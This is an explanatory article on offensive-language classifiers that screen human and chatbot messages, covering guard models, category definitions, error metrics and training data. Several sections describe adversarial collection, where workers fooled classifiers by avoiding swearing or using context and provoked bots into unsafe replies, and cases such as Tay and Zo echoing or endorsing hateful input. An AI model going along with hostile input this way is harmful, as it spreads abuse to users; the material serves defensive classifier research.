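# Offensive-language classifiers for human and chatbot messages in open-ended conversation

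## What an offensive-language classifier does in a chatbot

An offensive-language classifier is a model that estimates how likely a message is to be offensive, such as an insult, slur or threat. Chatbot developers run one alongside the model that writes the replies. The need is greatest in open-domain dialogue, which is conversation on any subject with no fixed task, because the chatbot can't decline everything outside a narrow topic, as a bot that only sells train tickets can.

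Suppose a person writes to such a bot, "My sister is late again. What do you think of people like that?" Before the bot answers, the classifier reads this turn (one message from either party) and returns a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for turns more likely to be offensive. The developers have chosen a threshold of 0.5, and the system flags any turn that scores above it as breaking the rule. This turn scores 0.06, so it passes, and the bot drafts a reply, "People like that are worthless, and you should tell her so." The classifier checks the draft before the person sees it and gives it a score of 0.83. The system drops the draft and sends something harmless instead, such as a stock apology or a change of subject. If the person had opened with a slur, the check on the human's messages would have stopped the exchange before the bot drafted anything.

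Researchers call this arrangement a two-stage system. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that reads both the human's turns and the bot's, with a safe substitute if either fails. A fantasy role-playing game from the same year also screened both sides. The design has changed little since. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a single safe-or-unsafe classification that developers can apply to the human's message before generation and to the reply after it. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety evaluation of Arabic language models, describes how some classifiers now label a reply token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), so they can intervene before the reply is finished. The text models in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service come with filters on both prompts (the model's input) and completions (its output).

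Not every service does this. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, asked four companion apps about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and pornography on their services from July to September 2025. Its report, *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, says that Chub AI and Nomi were not checking inputs and outputs across all the models they used, and that Chai was not checking outputs across all of its models. Because the questions were about those three kinds of material, the findings do not show how the apps handled insults.

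### Why the system reads both sides

People are often nasty to chatbots. Xu and colleagues collected the early evidence. Studies from 2005 and 2008 suggested that one in ten conversations between a human and a bot may contain unprovoked abuse of the bot, and a 2015 comparison found almost thirty times as much profanity when people talked to the bot Cleverbot as when they talked to another person. These studies are good evidence that abuse was common, but they are old and their bots were crude by present standards, so they are a poor guide to how common abuse is now.

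A chatbot's own messages can be a problem because developers train it on human conversation, including the offensive parts. *SAFETYKIT* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two resulting problems. In the "instigator effect", the bot itself produces harmful content. In the "yea-sayer effect", it responds badly to someone else's harmful content, typically by going along with it. The paper's example of the second is Zo, a Microsoft chatbot, which replied "Heck women :(" to the remark that women exaggerate their problems at work.

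Xu and colleagues observed that their models often copied the input, and that such models tend to agree rather than contradict, so a hateful message from the human makes a hateful reply more likely. Checking the human's messages therefore prevents some offensive replies, but not all of them, because an innocent question can still get an offensive answer, as in the exchange about the late sister. Removing offensive material from the training data is not enough either, because a model trained without hostile language has not learned how to answer it and may simply repeat it.

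Xu and colleagues paid people to provoke several bots into offensive replies, and collected about 79,000 messages. Annotators marked about 40% of the messages as offensive, and the bots had written a third of the offensive ones. Ordinary conversation would be much milder, since these people were trying to provoke the bots, but a classifier that read only the human's messages would have missed all the offensive messages from the bots.

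The best-known public failure is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft gave it the manner of a 19-year-old American girl and let it learn from the people who wrote to it. Some of them fed it racist and sexist phrases, and many of its worst tweets came from users simply telling it to repeat what they had just written. Microsoft took it down within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets. In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2017) argued that developers who let software learn directly from the public take on more than the ordinary burden of care.

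According to MIT Technology Review, the technology commentator Azeem Azhar thought Microsoft should have made Tay refuse certain words, such as "Holocaust", or answer them with a canned reply, and should have stopped it from repeating users' comments. Tay did have canned replies for a few sensitive subjects. A ban on repetition would have removed many of the bad tweets, but not all. For example, when asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered, "It was made up." A classifier that read only the reply would probably have let it through, because the words are inoffensive without the question. Blocking the word "Holocaust" in users' messages would have caught it, but Tay would then have refused every honest question about the subject.

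### Bots that pick replies and bots that compose them

How much the output check must catch depends on where the replies come from. A retrieval bot picks each reply from a stored collection. If the collection is a fixed list, people can read all of it before launch and delete anything offensive. A generative bot composes each reply one token at a time. Nobody has read most of what it writes, so those replies can only be checked after the model starts writing them and before the person sees them.

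Developers can check a fixed list of replies in advance, but a reply that looks harmless on the list can be awful in context. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "Yes, you should definitely do it!" as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?" A chatbot may also draw on text that nobody has read through, such as the day's news. An early version of Alana, a research chatbot, read out part of a news article saying that Santa Claus was "definitely dead", which is fine to tell an adult but not a child. Kuki, a bot that relies largely on hand-written rules to match patterns in the human's message, also produced some unsafe replies when Dinan and colleagues tested it alongside four generative models in their 2022 study. A fixed list therefore lets developers remove sentences that are offensive anywhere, but not those that become offensive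 only in context.

### Counting the errors

A chatbot's classifier can fail by letting an offensive message into the conversation (a false negative) or by flagging an acceptable one (a false positive). A false positive interrupts a harmless conversation, often with a reply that makes no sense to the user.

Take an invented batch of 1,000 messages, of which 50 are offensive. The share of offensive messages, here 5%, is the base rate. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier's verdicts fall out like this:

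| | Offensive | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

There are 20 false positives and 10 false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are offensive: 40 ÷ 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags: 40 ÷ 50, or 80%. A developer who wants a single number usually takes F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

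F1 = 2 × (0.667 × 0.80) ÷ (0.667 + 0.80) = 0.73

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier needs both to be high to get a good F1. Flagging all 1,000 messages would give perfect recall but only 5% precision. The ordinary average of those is 52.5%, while F1 is under 10%.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading here because most messages are acceptable. This classifier is right on 970 of 1,000 messages, or 97%, but a useless one that never flags anything would be right on 950, or 95%. F1 has the same problem when researchers average it over both classes in proportion to their size. For the table above, this weighted F1 is 0.97, while F1 for the offensive class alone is 0.73. Dinan and colleagues found a similar gap in 2019 on Wikipedia comments, about a tenth of which were offensive. A simple classifier based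 on averaged word vectors had a weighted F1 of 94.8%, only slightly below the 96.7% of one built on BERT, a much larger pre-trained language model. On the offensive class alone, the difference was much larger, at 71.4% against 83.4%. They preferred the offensive-class figure, and F1 below means that figure unless the text says otherwise.

None of these numbers belongs to the classifier alone, because all of them move with the threshold. Suppose the developers keep the same classifier and the same 1,000 messages and change only the cut-off:

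| Threshold | Flagged | Offensive among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 120 | 47 | 39% | 94% | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 67% | 80% | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 27 | 90% | 54% | 0.68 |

At a threshold of 0.3, the classifier misses only three offensive messages but flags 73 acceptable ones. At 0.8, it flags almost no acceptable messages but misses almost half the offensive ones. The middle row has the best F1, but it is not necessarily the right choice for every bot, because F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. Developers of a bot for schoolchildren have reason to weigh them differently from developers of a bot for adult novelists. Some vendors offer the choice in words instead of numbers. Microsoft, for example, sets its default filters to a severity threshold of "medium".

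### From forum comments to guard models

The first tools of this kind were built for websites rather than chatbots. Jigsaw, a technology incubator at Google, built Perspective, an online service that scores the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1, to help websites keep their forums and comment sections civil. Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation also assembled the Wikipedia comments mentioned above, which come from the pages where editors argue over articles. According to Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all later used Perspective to help evaluate their language models' output and reduce harmful training data. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*,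 the last day of service is 31 December 2026, because there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this sort.

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers adapted comment classifiers to dialogue. In 2019, Dinan and colleagues asked people to try to write offensive messages that the classifier would miss, and gave the classifier the earlier turns of the conversation as input. In 2020, Xu and colleagues extended the method to conversations between people and bots.

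The next change was to build the classifier from a large language model. Such a classifier is called a guard model. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) raised two main objections to using comment-moderation tools in a chatbot. The tools did not distinguish between judging a user, who mostly asks for things, and judging a bot, which mostly supplies them, and each tool enforced one fixed policy. Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023. Its input includes the policy, the conversation and an instruction about whose messages to assess. Its answer begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and the score is the probability that the model assigns to that first word.

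In guard models, offensive language is now usually one category among many. Llama Guard's policy has six categories, and the closest to offensive language is "Violence & Hate", which covers slurs and hatred aimed at traits such as race or religion, as well as help with planning violence. A plain insult such as "you're an idiot" fits none of the six. Of the 6,769 unsafe prompts in Llama Guard's training and test data, 1,750 fell under "Violence & Hate", fewer than half as many as under "Criminal Planning". Later policies use narrower categories. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA model that labels both the human's message and the reply. The model's default list of 24 categories has separate entries for identity hate, harassment, threats and profanity, alongside others such as malware, fraud and copyright.

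A guard model's published results may not show how well it detects offensive language. Singh and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.85 on prompts and 0.83 on responses across three text benchmarks, but these scores combine every kind of unsafe content. A model could reach such averages while doing well on requests for weapons and badly on insults.

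## Deciding what counts as offensive

Developers need a rule for what counts as offensive before they can collect any data. Labellers use the rule to mark example messages as offensive or acceptable, and the classifier learns from their marks. If labellers followed their own opinions instead, some would mark "you're an idiot" as offensive and others would accept it as banter. The classifier would then learn from contradictory examples, and its score for such messages would mean very little.

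Developers can define what counts as offensive in roughly three ways. They can rely on the labellers' common sense, draw up a fixed list of categories, or write a policy that the model reads each time it judges a message.

### A common-sense test

In 2019, Dinan and colleagues used a common-sense test that counted a message as offensive if it was not "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". They wanted to cover many kinds of unacceptable content without imposing their own definition of each, and they specified a stranger to mimic the setting of a public forum.

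The test is short enough for a labeller to remember, and it covers offences that nobody thought to list. Some of the collected messages were offensive only to a reader with some knowledge of the world, such as that many cultures find eating cats offensive, and a list of slurs and threats would not cover them.

But the test only works if labellers share an idea of what is friendly, and it suits some chatbots better than others. Someone who has talked to a companion bot every evening for a year may enjoy teasing that a stranger would not. A flag under this test also comes without a reason. Dinan and colleagues used Wikipedia comments that originally had six labels for bad messages (toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate), and merged all six into one offensive class. A developer using a classifier trained this way can't tell whether it flagged a message for a threat or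 for a swear word, and so can't block threats while letting swearing through.

### Lists of categories

A list of categories gives each flag a reason. It also creates gaps, and the gaps differ from one system to the next.

OpenAI offers developers a free moderation endpoint, an online service that scores text or images on each of 13 categories. Four of them deal with offensive language. "Harassment" covers harassing language towards any target. "Hate" covers only hate based on race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability or caste. Hateful content about other groups, such as chess players, counts as harassment. Both categories have a "threatening" version for messages that also include violence or serious harm.

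Llama Guard 4, the latest in Meta's series of guard models, has 14 categories, and only one, "Hate", is mainly about offensive language. The definition in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* covers negative stereotypes and content that is hateful towards people because of protected characteristics, including two that OpenAI's definition does not name, gender identity and serious disease. It does not cover insults unrelated to a protected characteristic, so "you're an idiot" has no category, as in the first Llama Guard.

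Llama Guard 4 covers threats awkwardly. Its model card, reproduced on Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page, lists threats and intimidation as examples of "Non-Violent Crimes" and puts verbal sexual harassment under "Sex-Related Crimes". Both categories are for responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" a crime, which describes a bot helping someone write a threatening letter better than a bot threatening the user. Meta also publishes longer definitions that developers can paste into the model's prompt and edit, but the ones for violent and non-violent crimes do not mention threats. A developer who cares about threats should probably add them to the definitions.

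Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, puts nearly everything in one place. Its category "Unethical Acts" includes hate speech, harassment, insults, threats and offensive language, along with things like discrimination and defamation. Here is where some common kinds of message fall under the published definitions:

| Kind of message | OpenAI endpoint | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
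| Insult to one person ("you're an idiot") | Harassment | No category | Unethical Acts |
| Hate towards a religion | Hate | Hate | Unethical Acts |
| Hate towards chess players | Harassment | No category | Unethical Acts |
| Threat to the reader | Harassment/threatening | Non-Violent Crimes, on the model card's wording | Unethical Acts |
| Swearing at nobody ("where's my damn bus?") | No category | No category | Unclear: "offensive language" might include it |

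None of the three has a category for profanity alone, though NVIDIA's Nemotron model does. Developers of a bot for children who choose OpenAI's endpoint or Llama Guard would need something else to catch swearing, perhaps just a word list.

The table describes the definitions, not how the models behave. A model may well flag "you're an idiot" even if it has no category for insults, because the message resembles hateful ones in its training data. But that would be accidental, and a later version might not flag the same message. OpenAI warns that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its endpoint, and that developers who rely on the category scores may need to recalibrate their rules.

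Narrower categories give developers more control, but they can be harder to detect. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* gives each category a score based on precision and recall across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI's September 2024 moderation model scored 0.832 on harassment but 0.637 on threatening harassment, and 0.790 on hate but 0.711 on threatening hate. The threatening categories may score lower partly because they have fewer examples, which tends to lower this kind of score.

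### Degrees of offence

A rule can also distinguish between mild and serious cases. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that the Singapore government uses, with a list of harms written for local needs. Some categories have two levels, such as discriminatory remarks (level 1) and hate speech (level 2). Any message that reaches level 2 also counts as level 1, so the developers built the classifier never to give level 2 a higher probability than level 1. A cautious service can block both levels, and a more permissive one can block only hate speech.

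According to *SalamahBench*, Qwen3Guard labels a message safe, unsafe or controversial, and adds the category of harm. Developers treat controversial messages as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

The choice of mode makes a big difference. In one set of results in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the 4-billion-parameter model scored lower in loose mode on all 11 tests, falling from 84.8 to 40.5 on one of them. The model and the messages were the same in both modes, so the drop came entirely from how the rule treats borderline cases. The report's average for Qwen3Guard uses the better mode for each benchmark. Developers of a real chatbot have to pick a mode before they know which suits their users, so they can expect somewhat worse results than that average.

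This is a problem for comparing classifiers. If a benchmark counts personal insults as unsafe and a classifier's rule does not, the classifier loses points for following its own rule. Llama Guard 4's model card leaves out comparisons with competitors for this reason. Tan and colleagues compared systems, but they first had to translate every system's categories into their own six and ignore any flags outside them. Before trusting a published F1 score, a developer should check whether the benchmark's definition of offensive is close to the one the chatbot needs.

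### Polite messages on difficult subjects

Even a good definition of offensive language doesn't cover many topics that developers may not want a chatbot to discuss. For example, "Which religion is the true one?" and "Can I double my dose of these pills?" are polite questions. In 2020, Xu and colleagues tested their offensive-language classifier on messages about politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sexual topics, and it flagged only 9.61% of them.

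Most messages on these subjects are not offensive, so the classifier had not failed. The score measures how offensive a message is, not its subject, so a lower threshold would not have helped much. It would have flagged more borderline insults on every subject and still missed the polite question about pills. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a separate classifier to recognise these subjects so that the bot could avoid them.

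Topic classifiers flag honest questions about religion along with hostile ones. This may be fine for a bot meant for chatting about hobbies, but not for a homework helper. Some guard models now include sensitive subjects among their main categories. Llama Guard, for example, has categories for "Specialized Advice" and for false information about elections. Developers who only want to catch offensive language can leave those categories out of the prompt. Otherwise, the model will also flag messages that aren't offensive.

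### When labellers disagree

Whichever rule the developers choose, labellers will disagree about some messages. The usual solution is to take a majority vote, which discards the disagreement. A message that 49% of labellers find offensive is then marked acceptable, the same as one that none of them do.

In a 2020 study by Xu and colleagues, the people who were provoking the bot marked each of its replies as safe or unsafe. For an unsafe reply, they also guessed how much of the population would agree with them: almost nobody, less than 10%, less than half, or more than half. Three other people then checked the labels. The scale lets a labeller object to a reply while admitting that few others would. But each estimate is one person's guess, and people are not necessarily good at guessing what strangers find offensive.

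Asking many people is more reliable. Aroyo and colleagues did this in 2023 for the DICES dataset, which contains conversations between a chatbot and people trying to provoke it. In one part, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations for safety. In the other, 173 people from the United States and India rated 990 conversations, each of which received about 60 to 70 ratings. The dataset includes the individual ratings and details such as each rater's age group, gender and ethnicity, so a developer can check whether one group objects to a conversation much more than another.

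With 123 raters, the developers can choose how many objections make a message offensive. If 40 of them (33%) object to a reply, it passes under a majority rule but fails under a rule that flags anything over 10%. With only three raters, the share who object can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the developers could not tell a reply that a tenth of people object to from one that a third object to.

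Very few projects can afford 123 labellers for each message. A cheaper option is to use a few labellers for most messages and a larger group for those on which the first few disagree. Either way, developers should write down the cut-off with the definitions, because it is part of the rule. A bot for the general public might reasonably have a lower cut-off than one for a group of friends who chose its tone themselves.

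### Policies that the model reads

With a fixed list, changing the rule usually means labelling new data and retraining the classifier. A policy-reading model avoids this by judging the conversation against a policy that the developer writes in ordinary language and includes in the model's input. The developer can change the rule by editing the policy.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a model of this kind, with 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions. It can list the policy rules a conversation breaks, and it explains its verdict. This flexibility is still unusual. The benchmark *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models and found only four that could sort prompts into user-defined categories. They included gpt-oss-safeguard and Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard. The distinction between fixed and user-defined categories is slightly blurred, because Meta trained Llama Guard on its own list but also invites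 developers to edit the definitions.

The same message can be allowed under one policy and forbidden under another. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives short rule sets for several online settings, and each allows everything it does not forbid. The rules for live chat at an esports event forbid hate based on sexual orientation or religion, insults about gender, and discrimination over disability. The rules for shopping reviews forbid all insults, immoral behaviour, and hate based on nationality or sexual orientation.

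Suppose someone writes, "Nice choice, you clown." Under the esports rules, the classifier should let the message pass, because the insult is not about gender, sexual orientation, religion or disability and so fits no forbidden category. The classifier should flag it under the shopping rules, which forbid all insults. Both rule sets would forbid "Nice choice, you play like a girl."

Suppose someone writes that people from a certain country are vermin. The shopping rules forbid this as hate based on nationality, while the esports rules allow it because nationality is not on their list. A real esports company would presumably not want that, but a model that follows the policy faithfully has to let the message through. When a model works directly from the policy text, an omission in the text immediately becomes an error in the chatbot, so a policy is worth testing on messages its author did not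 have in mind.

### Do models follow the policy they are given?

Dong and colleagues gave 2,000 messages to more than 20 large language models under four rule sets, including the two above. The models often failed to adjust their classifications when the rules changed, especially when a rule set permitted something that models normally learn to treat as harmful. A model may therefore flag "you clown" in esports chat even if the developer's rules allow it.

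In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) wrote three rules and asked four models to judge the same messages under each one in turn. The appearance rule forbids strongly offensive wording but allows mild, joking or quoted words. The intention rule forbids messages whose author has a harmful purpose, whatever the wording. The demonstration rule forbids messages that contain usable instructions for doing harm.

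On online comments, the models caught 83% to 94% of the messages that broke the appearance rule, but only 57% to 63% of their verdicts were right, mostly because they also flagged words that the rule excluded. With the intention rule, they instead missed too many violations. GPT-5.2 caught only 33% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 25%. For offensive language, these patterns mean that a friendly "damn" gets flagged while a cruel remark without swear words gets through.

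The clearest failure was on real conversations between users and a chatbot. Among messages that broke only one of the two rules, intention or demonstration, the four models labeled just 6% to 17% correctly under both rules. For example, "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" shows a harmful purpose but contains no instructions, so it broke only the intention rule. Llama 3.1 70B labeled it unsafe under both.

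These figures depend on labels that came largely from another model, GPT-4.1. It scored each message on six scales, such as how offensive the wording was and how neutral the author seemed, and the researchers used fixed cut-offs to turn the scores into a verdict under each rule. They also asked five people to label 200 of the messages. The majority answer matched the automatic labels 82% of the time for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for demonstration. This agreement is too high for labelling errors to explain a result as low as 6%. Even with written definitions to follow, two people gave the same answer on average 70% of the time for appearance and 71% for intention. Newer models than these four may do better.

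Real policies have more than one rule, and their rules interact. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models apply such policies, using 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The easiest policies have about 16 independent rules. The middle ones have about 29, including exceptions that cancel other rules and conditions that make them stricter. The hardest have about 33 and use invented concepts that the model has to learn from the policy. A model gets a conversation right only if it names every rule that the conversation breaks, about six on average, and no others.

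| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This task is much harder than what most chatbots need, since the system usually only has to detect whether a message breaks any rule. A model that finds five of six broken rules scores zero here but would still flag the message. The last column is also an artificial test, because few companies write their policies in invented terms. The low scores therefore do not show that gpt-oss-safeguard would miss most insults.

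With independent rules, a common mistake was to judge a phrase without accounting for who said it or whether they meant it. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a remark as the chatbot's own opinion even when the chatbot had attributed it to someone else or denied it. An offensive-language classifier that makes this mistake will flag a chatbot for quoting an insult to explain why it is hurtful.

The middle column is the most useful for a developer. When the researchers gave gpt-oss-safeguard the whole policy, it failed almost completely on exceptions and conditions, scoring 2.0%. Its score rose to 42.3% when they asked about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant parts of the policy. This method requires one judgment per rule, or about 29 per conversation at that level, which is a lot to run before each reply. A short policy therefore needs less computation, and it is also easier to follow. It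 also seems sensible to put each exception in the same sentence as the rule it changes, for example "Flag personal insults, unless the speaker is quoting someone else to criticise them", so that the model does not have to find it several paragraphs later.

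## Collecting labelled conversations to train on

Once developers have a rule, they need thousands of example messages labelled according to it. A classifier can only learn distinctions that its examples contain. If the word "kill" appears only in threats, for instance, the classifier will probably flag "I'll kill the dragon" too. Developers can copy messages from forums, pay people to write them, save them from real conversations with chatbots, or have a language model write them. Each source leaves out some of what people and chatbots say to each other, so most classifiers learn from a mixture.

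### Comments from forums

Messages that people have already posted in public cost the least to collect. Wikipedia Toxic Comments, the set of about 150,000 comments that Dinan and colleagues used in 2019, grew out of a project that Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) describe in *Ex Machina*. They started with 63 million comments and paid people to label a random sample of 37,611. Only about 340 of these (0.9%) were personal attacks, which is very few to train on, so they added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking the five comments around each block. Of these, 16.9% were attacks, which raised the share in the combined set to 11.7%.

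The extra comments solved the shortage but made the data less typical. Attacks were now 13 times as common as on Wikipedia itself. About 97% of the attacks came from users whom Wikipedia had blocked, so the classifier was trained on few attacks by people who had avoided being blocked, perhaps by being subtler.

At least ten people labelled each comment. The researchers trained some models on the majority verdict and others on the share of labellers who saw an attack, so a comment that seven out of ten labellers considered an attack counted as 0.7. Training on the share worked better, even for predicting the majority verdict, and required no extra labelling. With the best model, the chance of scoring a random attack above a random harmless comment rose slightly, from 95.9% to 96.6%.

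Forum comments differ a lot from chat messages. *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) reports that the Wikipedia comments average 65 tokens, while messages to the three chatbots in the study average between 5 and 7. "Wikipedia", "article" and "edit" are among the most common words in the comments. The set also leaves out the discussion before each comment, so a classifier can't learn from it why "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is sometimes an awful reply.

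### Messages written to order

Developers can fill some of these gaps by paying people to write short, chatty insults. In 2019, Dinan and colleagues paid online workers to write 3,000 messages that failed their common-sense test. They trained one classifier on more than 100,000 Wikipedia comments and another on the same comments plus these messages. On new messages of the same kind, the first classifier had an F1 score of 68.1 out of 100 and the second had 88.0.

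People who have to invent offensive messages tend to write obvious ones. In a sample of 100 of these messages, 60 were bullying, and 18.2% of the full set contained a word from a list of obscenities. A classifier can catch many such messages by recognising offensive words, and it learns little about insults made of ordinary words.

### Messages written to fool the classifier

Adversarial collection is a way to get the less obvious messages. Developers ask people to defeat the current classifier, or to provoke the chatbot, and then train on whatever works. Dinan and colleagues did the first of these in four steps:

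1. Build it: they trained a classifier, based on BERT, on the Wikipedia comments.
2. Break it: crowdworkers tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. They could earn up to five points, with two attempts at each, and saw the verdict after every attempt. Half the time they also got a topic, such as bowling or Gouda cheese, to keep the messages varied.
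3. Fix it: after collecting 1,000 offensive messages, the researchers trained a new classifier on these and the Wikipedia comments.
4. Repeat: in later rounds, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the newest one. Each new classifier learned from the messages of all rounds so far.

The points had no effect on pay, but they show how quickly the game became harder:

| Collection | Average score out of 5 | Messages with profanity | Messages with "not" |
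|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (no classifier to fool) | – | 18.2% | 2.8% |
| Round 1 | 4.56 | 2.6% | 5.8% |
| Round 2 | 2.56 | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| Round 3 | 1.6 | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| Round 4, replying within a conversation | 2.89 | 1.6% | 4.9% |

The original classifier had done well on Wikipedia comments, but workers could easily fool it, mostly by avoiding swearing. They also used "not" more often. Compared with the ordinary messages, more messages in a sample from round 1 used figurative language (19% against 11%) or required knowledge of the world (14% against 8%). By round 3 most attempts failed.

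In the fourth round, the researchers showed workers part of a conversation and asked them to continue it offensively. Scores went up again, because a worker could now use the other person's words. When one speaker mentioned loving to read, a worker replied, "reading the menu doesnt count". The classifier had learned from single messages, so it could not detect the insult. Including the earlier turns improved detection on this data.

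To find out whether the game was worth the trouble, Dinan and colleagues compared the 3,000 messages from the first three rounds with the 3,000 ordinary ones. The table gives F1 for three classifiers on held-out examples of each kind:

| Training data | Wikipedia comments | Ordinary messages | Adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments only | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0 |
| Wikipedia comments and ordinary messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
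| Wikipedia comments and adversarial messages | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

The zero is by design, because the researchers kept only messages that this classifier had missed. The important comparison is 67.6 against 41.8. Both classifiers had the same number of new examples, so the difference comes from the kind of example. On the messages from round 3 alone, the gap was wider, at 59.9 against 13.7.

Each test favours the classifier trained on similar messages, but the adversarial test is probably closer to what a determined user would try. Adversarial training lowered F1 on Wikipedia comments from 83.3 to 78.0 because the classifier flagged more acceptable comments, even though it also caught slightly more offensive ones.

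### Where the safe examples came from

The crowdworkers wrote only offensive messages, so Dinan and colleagues took safe ones from ConvAI2, a collection of conversations in which pairs of people get to know each other by discussing their interests. Two other people checked that each message was acceptable. The researchers then mixed in nine safe messages for every offensive one.

These conversations are unusually polite. Xu and colleagues note that the people who wrote them were told not to use toxic language. In their tests, a list of unsafe words matched only 0.3% of the human messages in ConvAI2, compared with 8.8% on Reddit.

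Almost none of the safe chat messages were angry, coarse or spoken by a character in a story, which is a serious weakness because plenty of such messages are acceptable. "My boss is a bloody nightmare" and "Draw your sword, coward!" look more like the offensive examples than like a chat about pets. A classifier can do well on this data partly by learning to tell small talk from everything else. The test would not reveal this mistake, because its safe messages came from the same small talk.

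The Wikipedia comments helped a little because editors can be heated without being abusive, but editors rarely threaten each other while playing a character. The training command that Dinan and colleagues published gives these comments three times the weight of each of the other two sets.

The game made the imbalance worse. Workers earned points for offensive messages that the classifier missed, but not for acceptable messages that it flagged. Each repair therefore trained the classifier on new kinds of offence without correcting its false positives. This may partly explain the fall in performance on Wikipedia comments. A developer could also run the game in reverse, asking people for harmless messages that the classifier flags, and train on those too.

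### Provoking a chatbot

The 2019 messages all came from people. A classifier that also checks a chatbot's replies should see some chatbot replies during training. Xu and colleagues collected such replies in 2020 by having crowdworkers provoke bots. Each conversation had 14 messages, and the human went first.

The collection, called Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and bots wrote a third of those. The safe messages come from the same conversations as the offensive ones, which partly corrects the weakness of the 2019 data. They include uncomfortable but acceptable questions and calm answers to insults, so a classifier can't separate the two classes just by recognising small talk.

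Earlier classifiers from the same team had an F1 of about 61 on the new test set. Training on the new conversations as well raised it to 80.8. A version given only the last message still reached 78.3, so most of the gain came from the new examples rather than the added context. The test conversations came from the same project as the training ones, which helped raise the scores. On the older test sets, F1 fell by only one or two points compared with a classifier of the same size, a much smaller drop than in 2019.

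The instructions to workers had a large effect on what they produced. Many workers began by swearing at the bot, which was of little use because existing classifiers already caught swearing. Xu and colleagues rewrote the instructions to suggest asking open questions about sensitive topics instead. They then estimated the effect of this change with a logistic regression, a statistical model of how each factor changes the odds of an outcome. The regression also accounted for which bot the worker was talking to and how experienced the worker was.

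With the new instructions, the odds that a worker's own message was offensive fell by about 30%, and the odds that the worker marked the bot's reply as unsafe doubled. But when other people checked those replies later, the odds that they found them unsafe rose by only about 20%. Workers had probably become quicker to call a reply unsafe, as well as better at provoking one. Having other people check the labels is worthwhile, because someone whose job is to provoke bad replies has a reason to label replies as bad.

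Workers also got better at provoking unsafe replies with practice. Within a conversation, the odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15% with each message, as workers found the bot's weak points. Workers who went on to do many tasks were also better than others on their first task. Xu and colleagues recommend long conversations and letting people repeat the task. That is efficient, but a few enthusiasts may then write much of the data, and the classifier may learn their favourite tricks better than anyone else's.

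### Messages from real users

People paid to provoke don't behave like ordinary users, and the best way to learn what ordinary users write is to look at real conversations. Cercas Curry and colleagues collected 6,837 user messages to three systems: the research chatbot Alana, a bot that sold carbon offsets for flights, and a version of ELIZA, a simple imitation of a psychotherapist. Eight gender studies students labelled the messages on a scale from friendly to strongly abusive, with at least three students labelling each message.

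The bot was the target of 92% of the abuse. About 40% was sexual harassment, and attacks over disability, origin or sexual orientation were very rare. In a comparison set of abusive tweets, fewer than half were aimed at the person being addressed. A classifier trained on such tweets gets many examples of hatred towards groups, but few of crude advances to the listener.

Abuse is a small part of most logs, as it is on Wikipedia. When the researchers labelled everything from the carbon-offset bot, only 6.7% of the labels were for abuse. For the other two systems, they used lists of profanities and hate terms to find conversations likely to contain abuse. This risks collecting only abuse that contains the listed terms, so they also sampled conversations with none of those terms.

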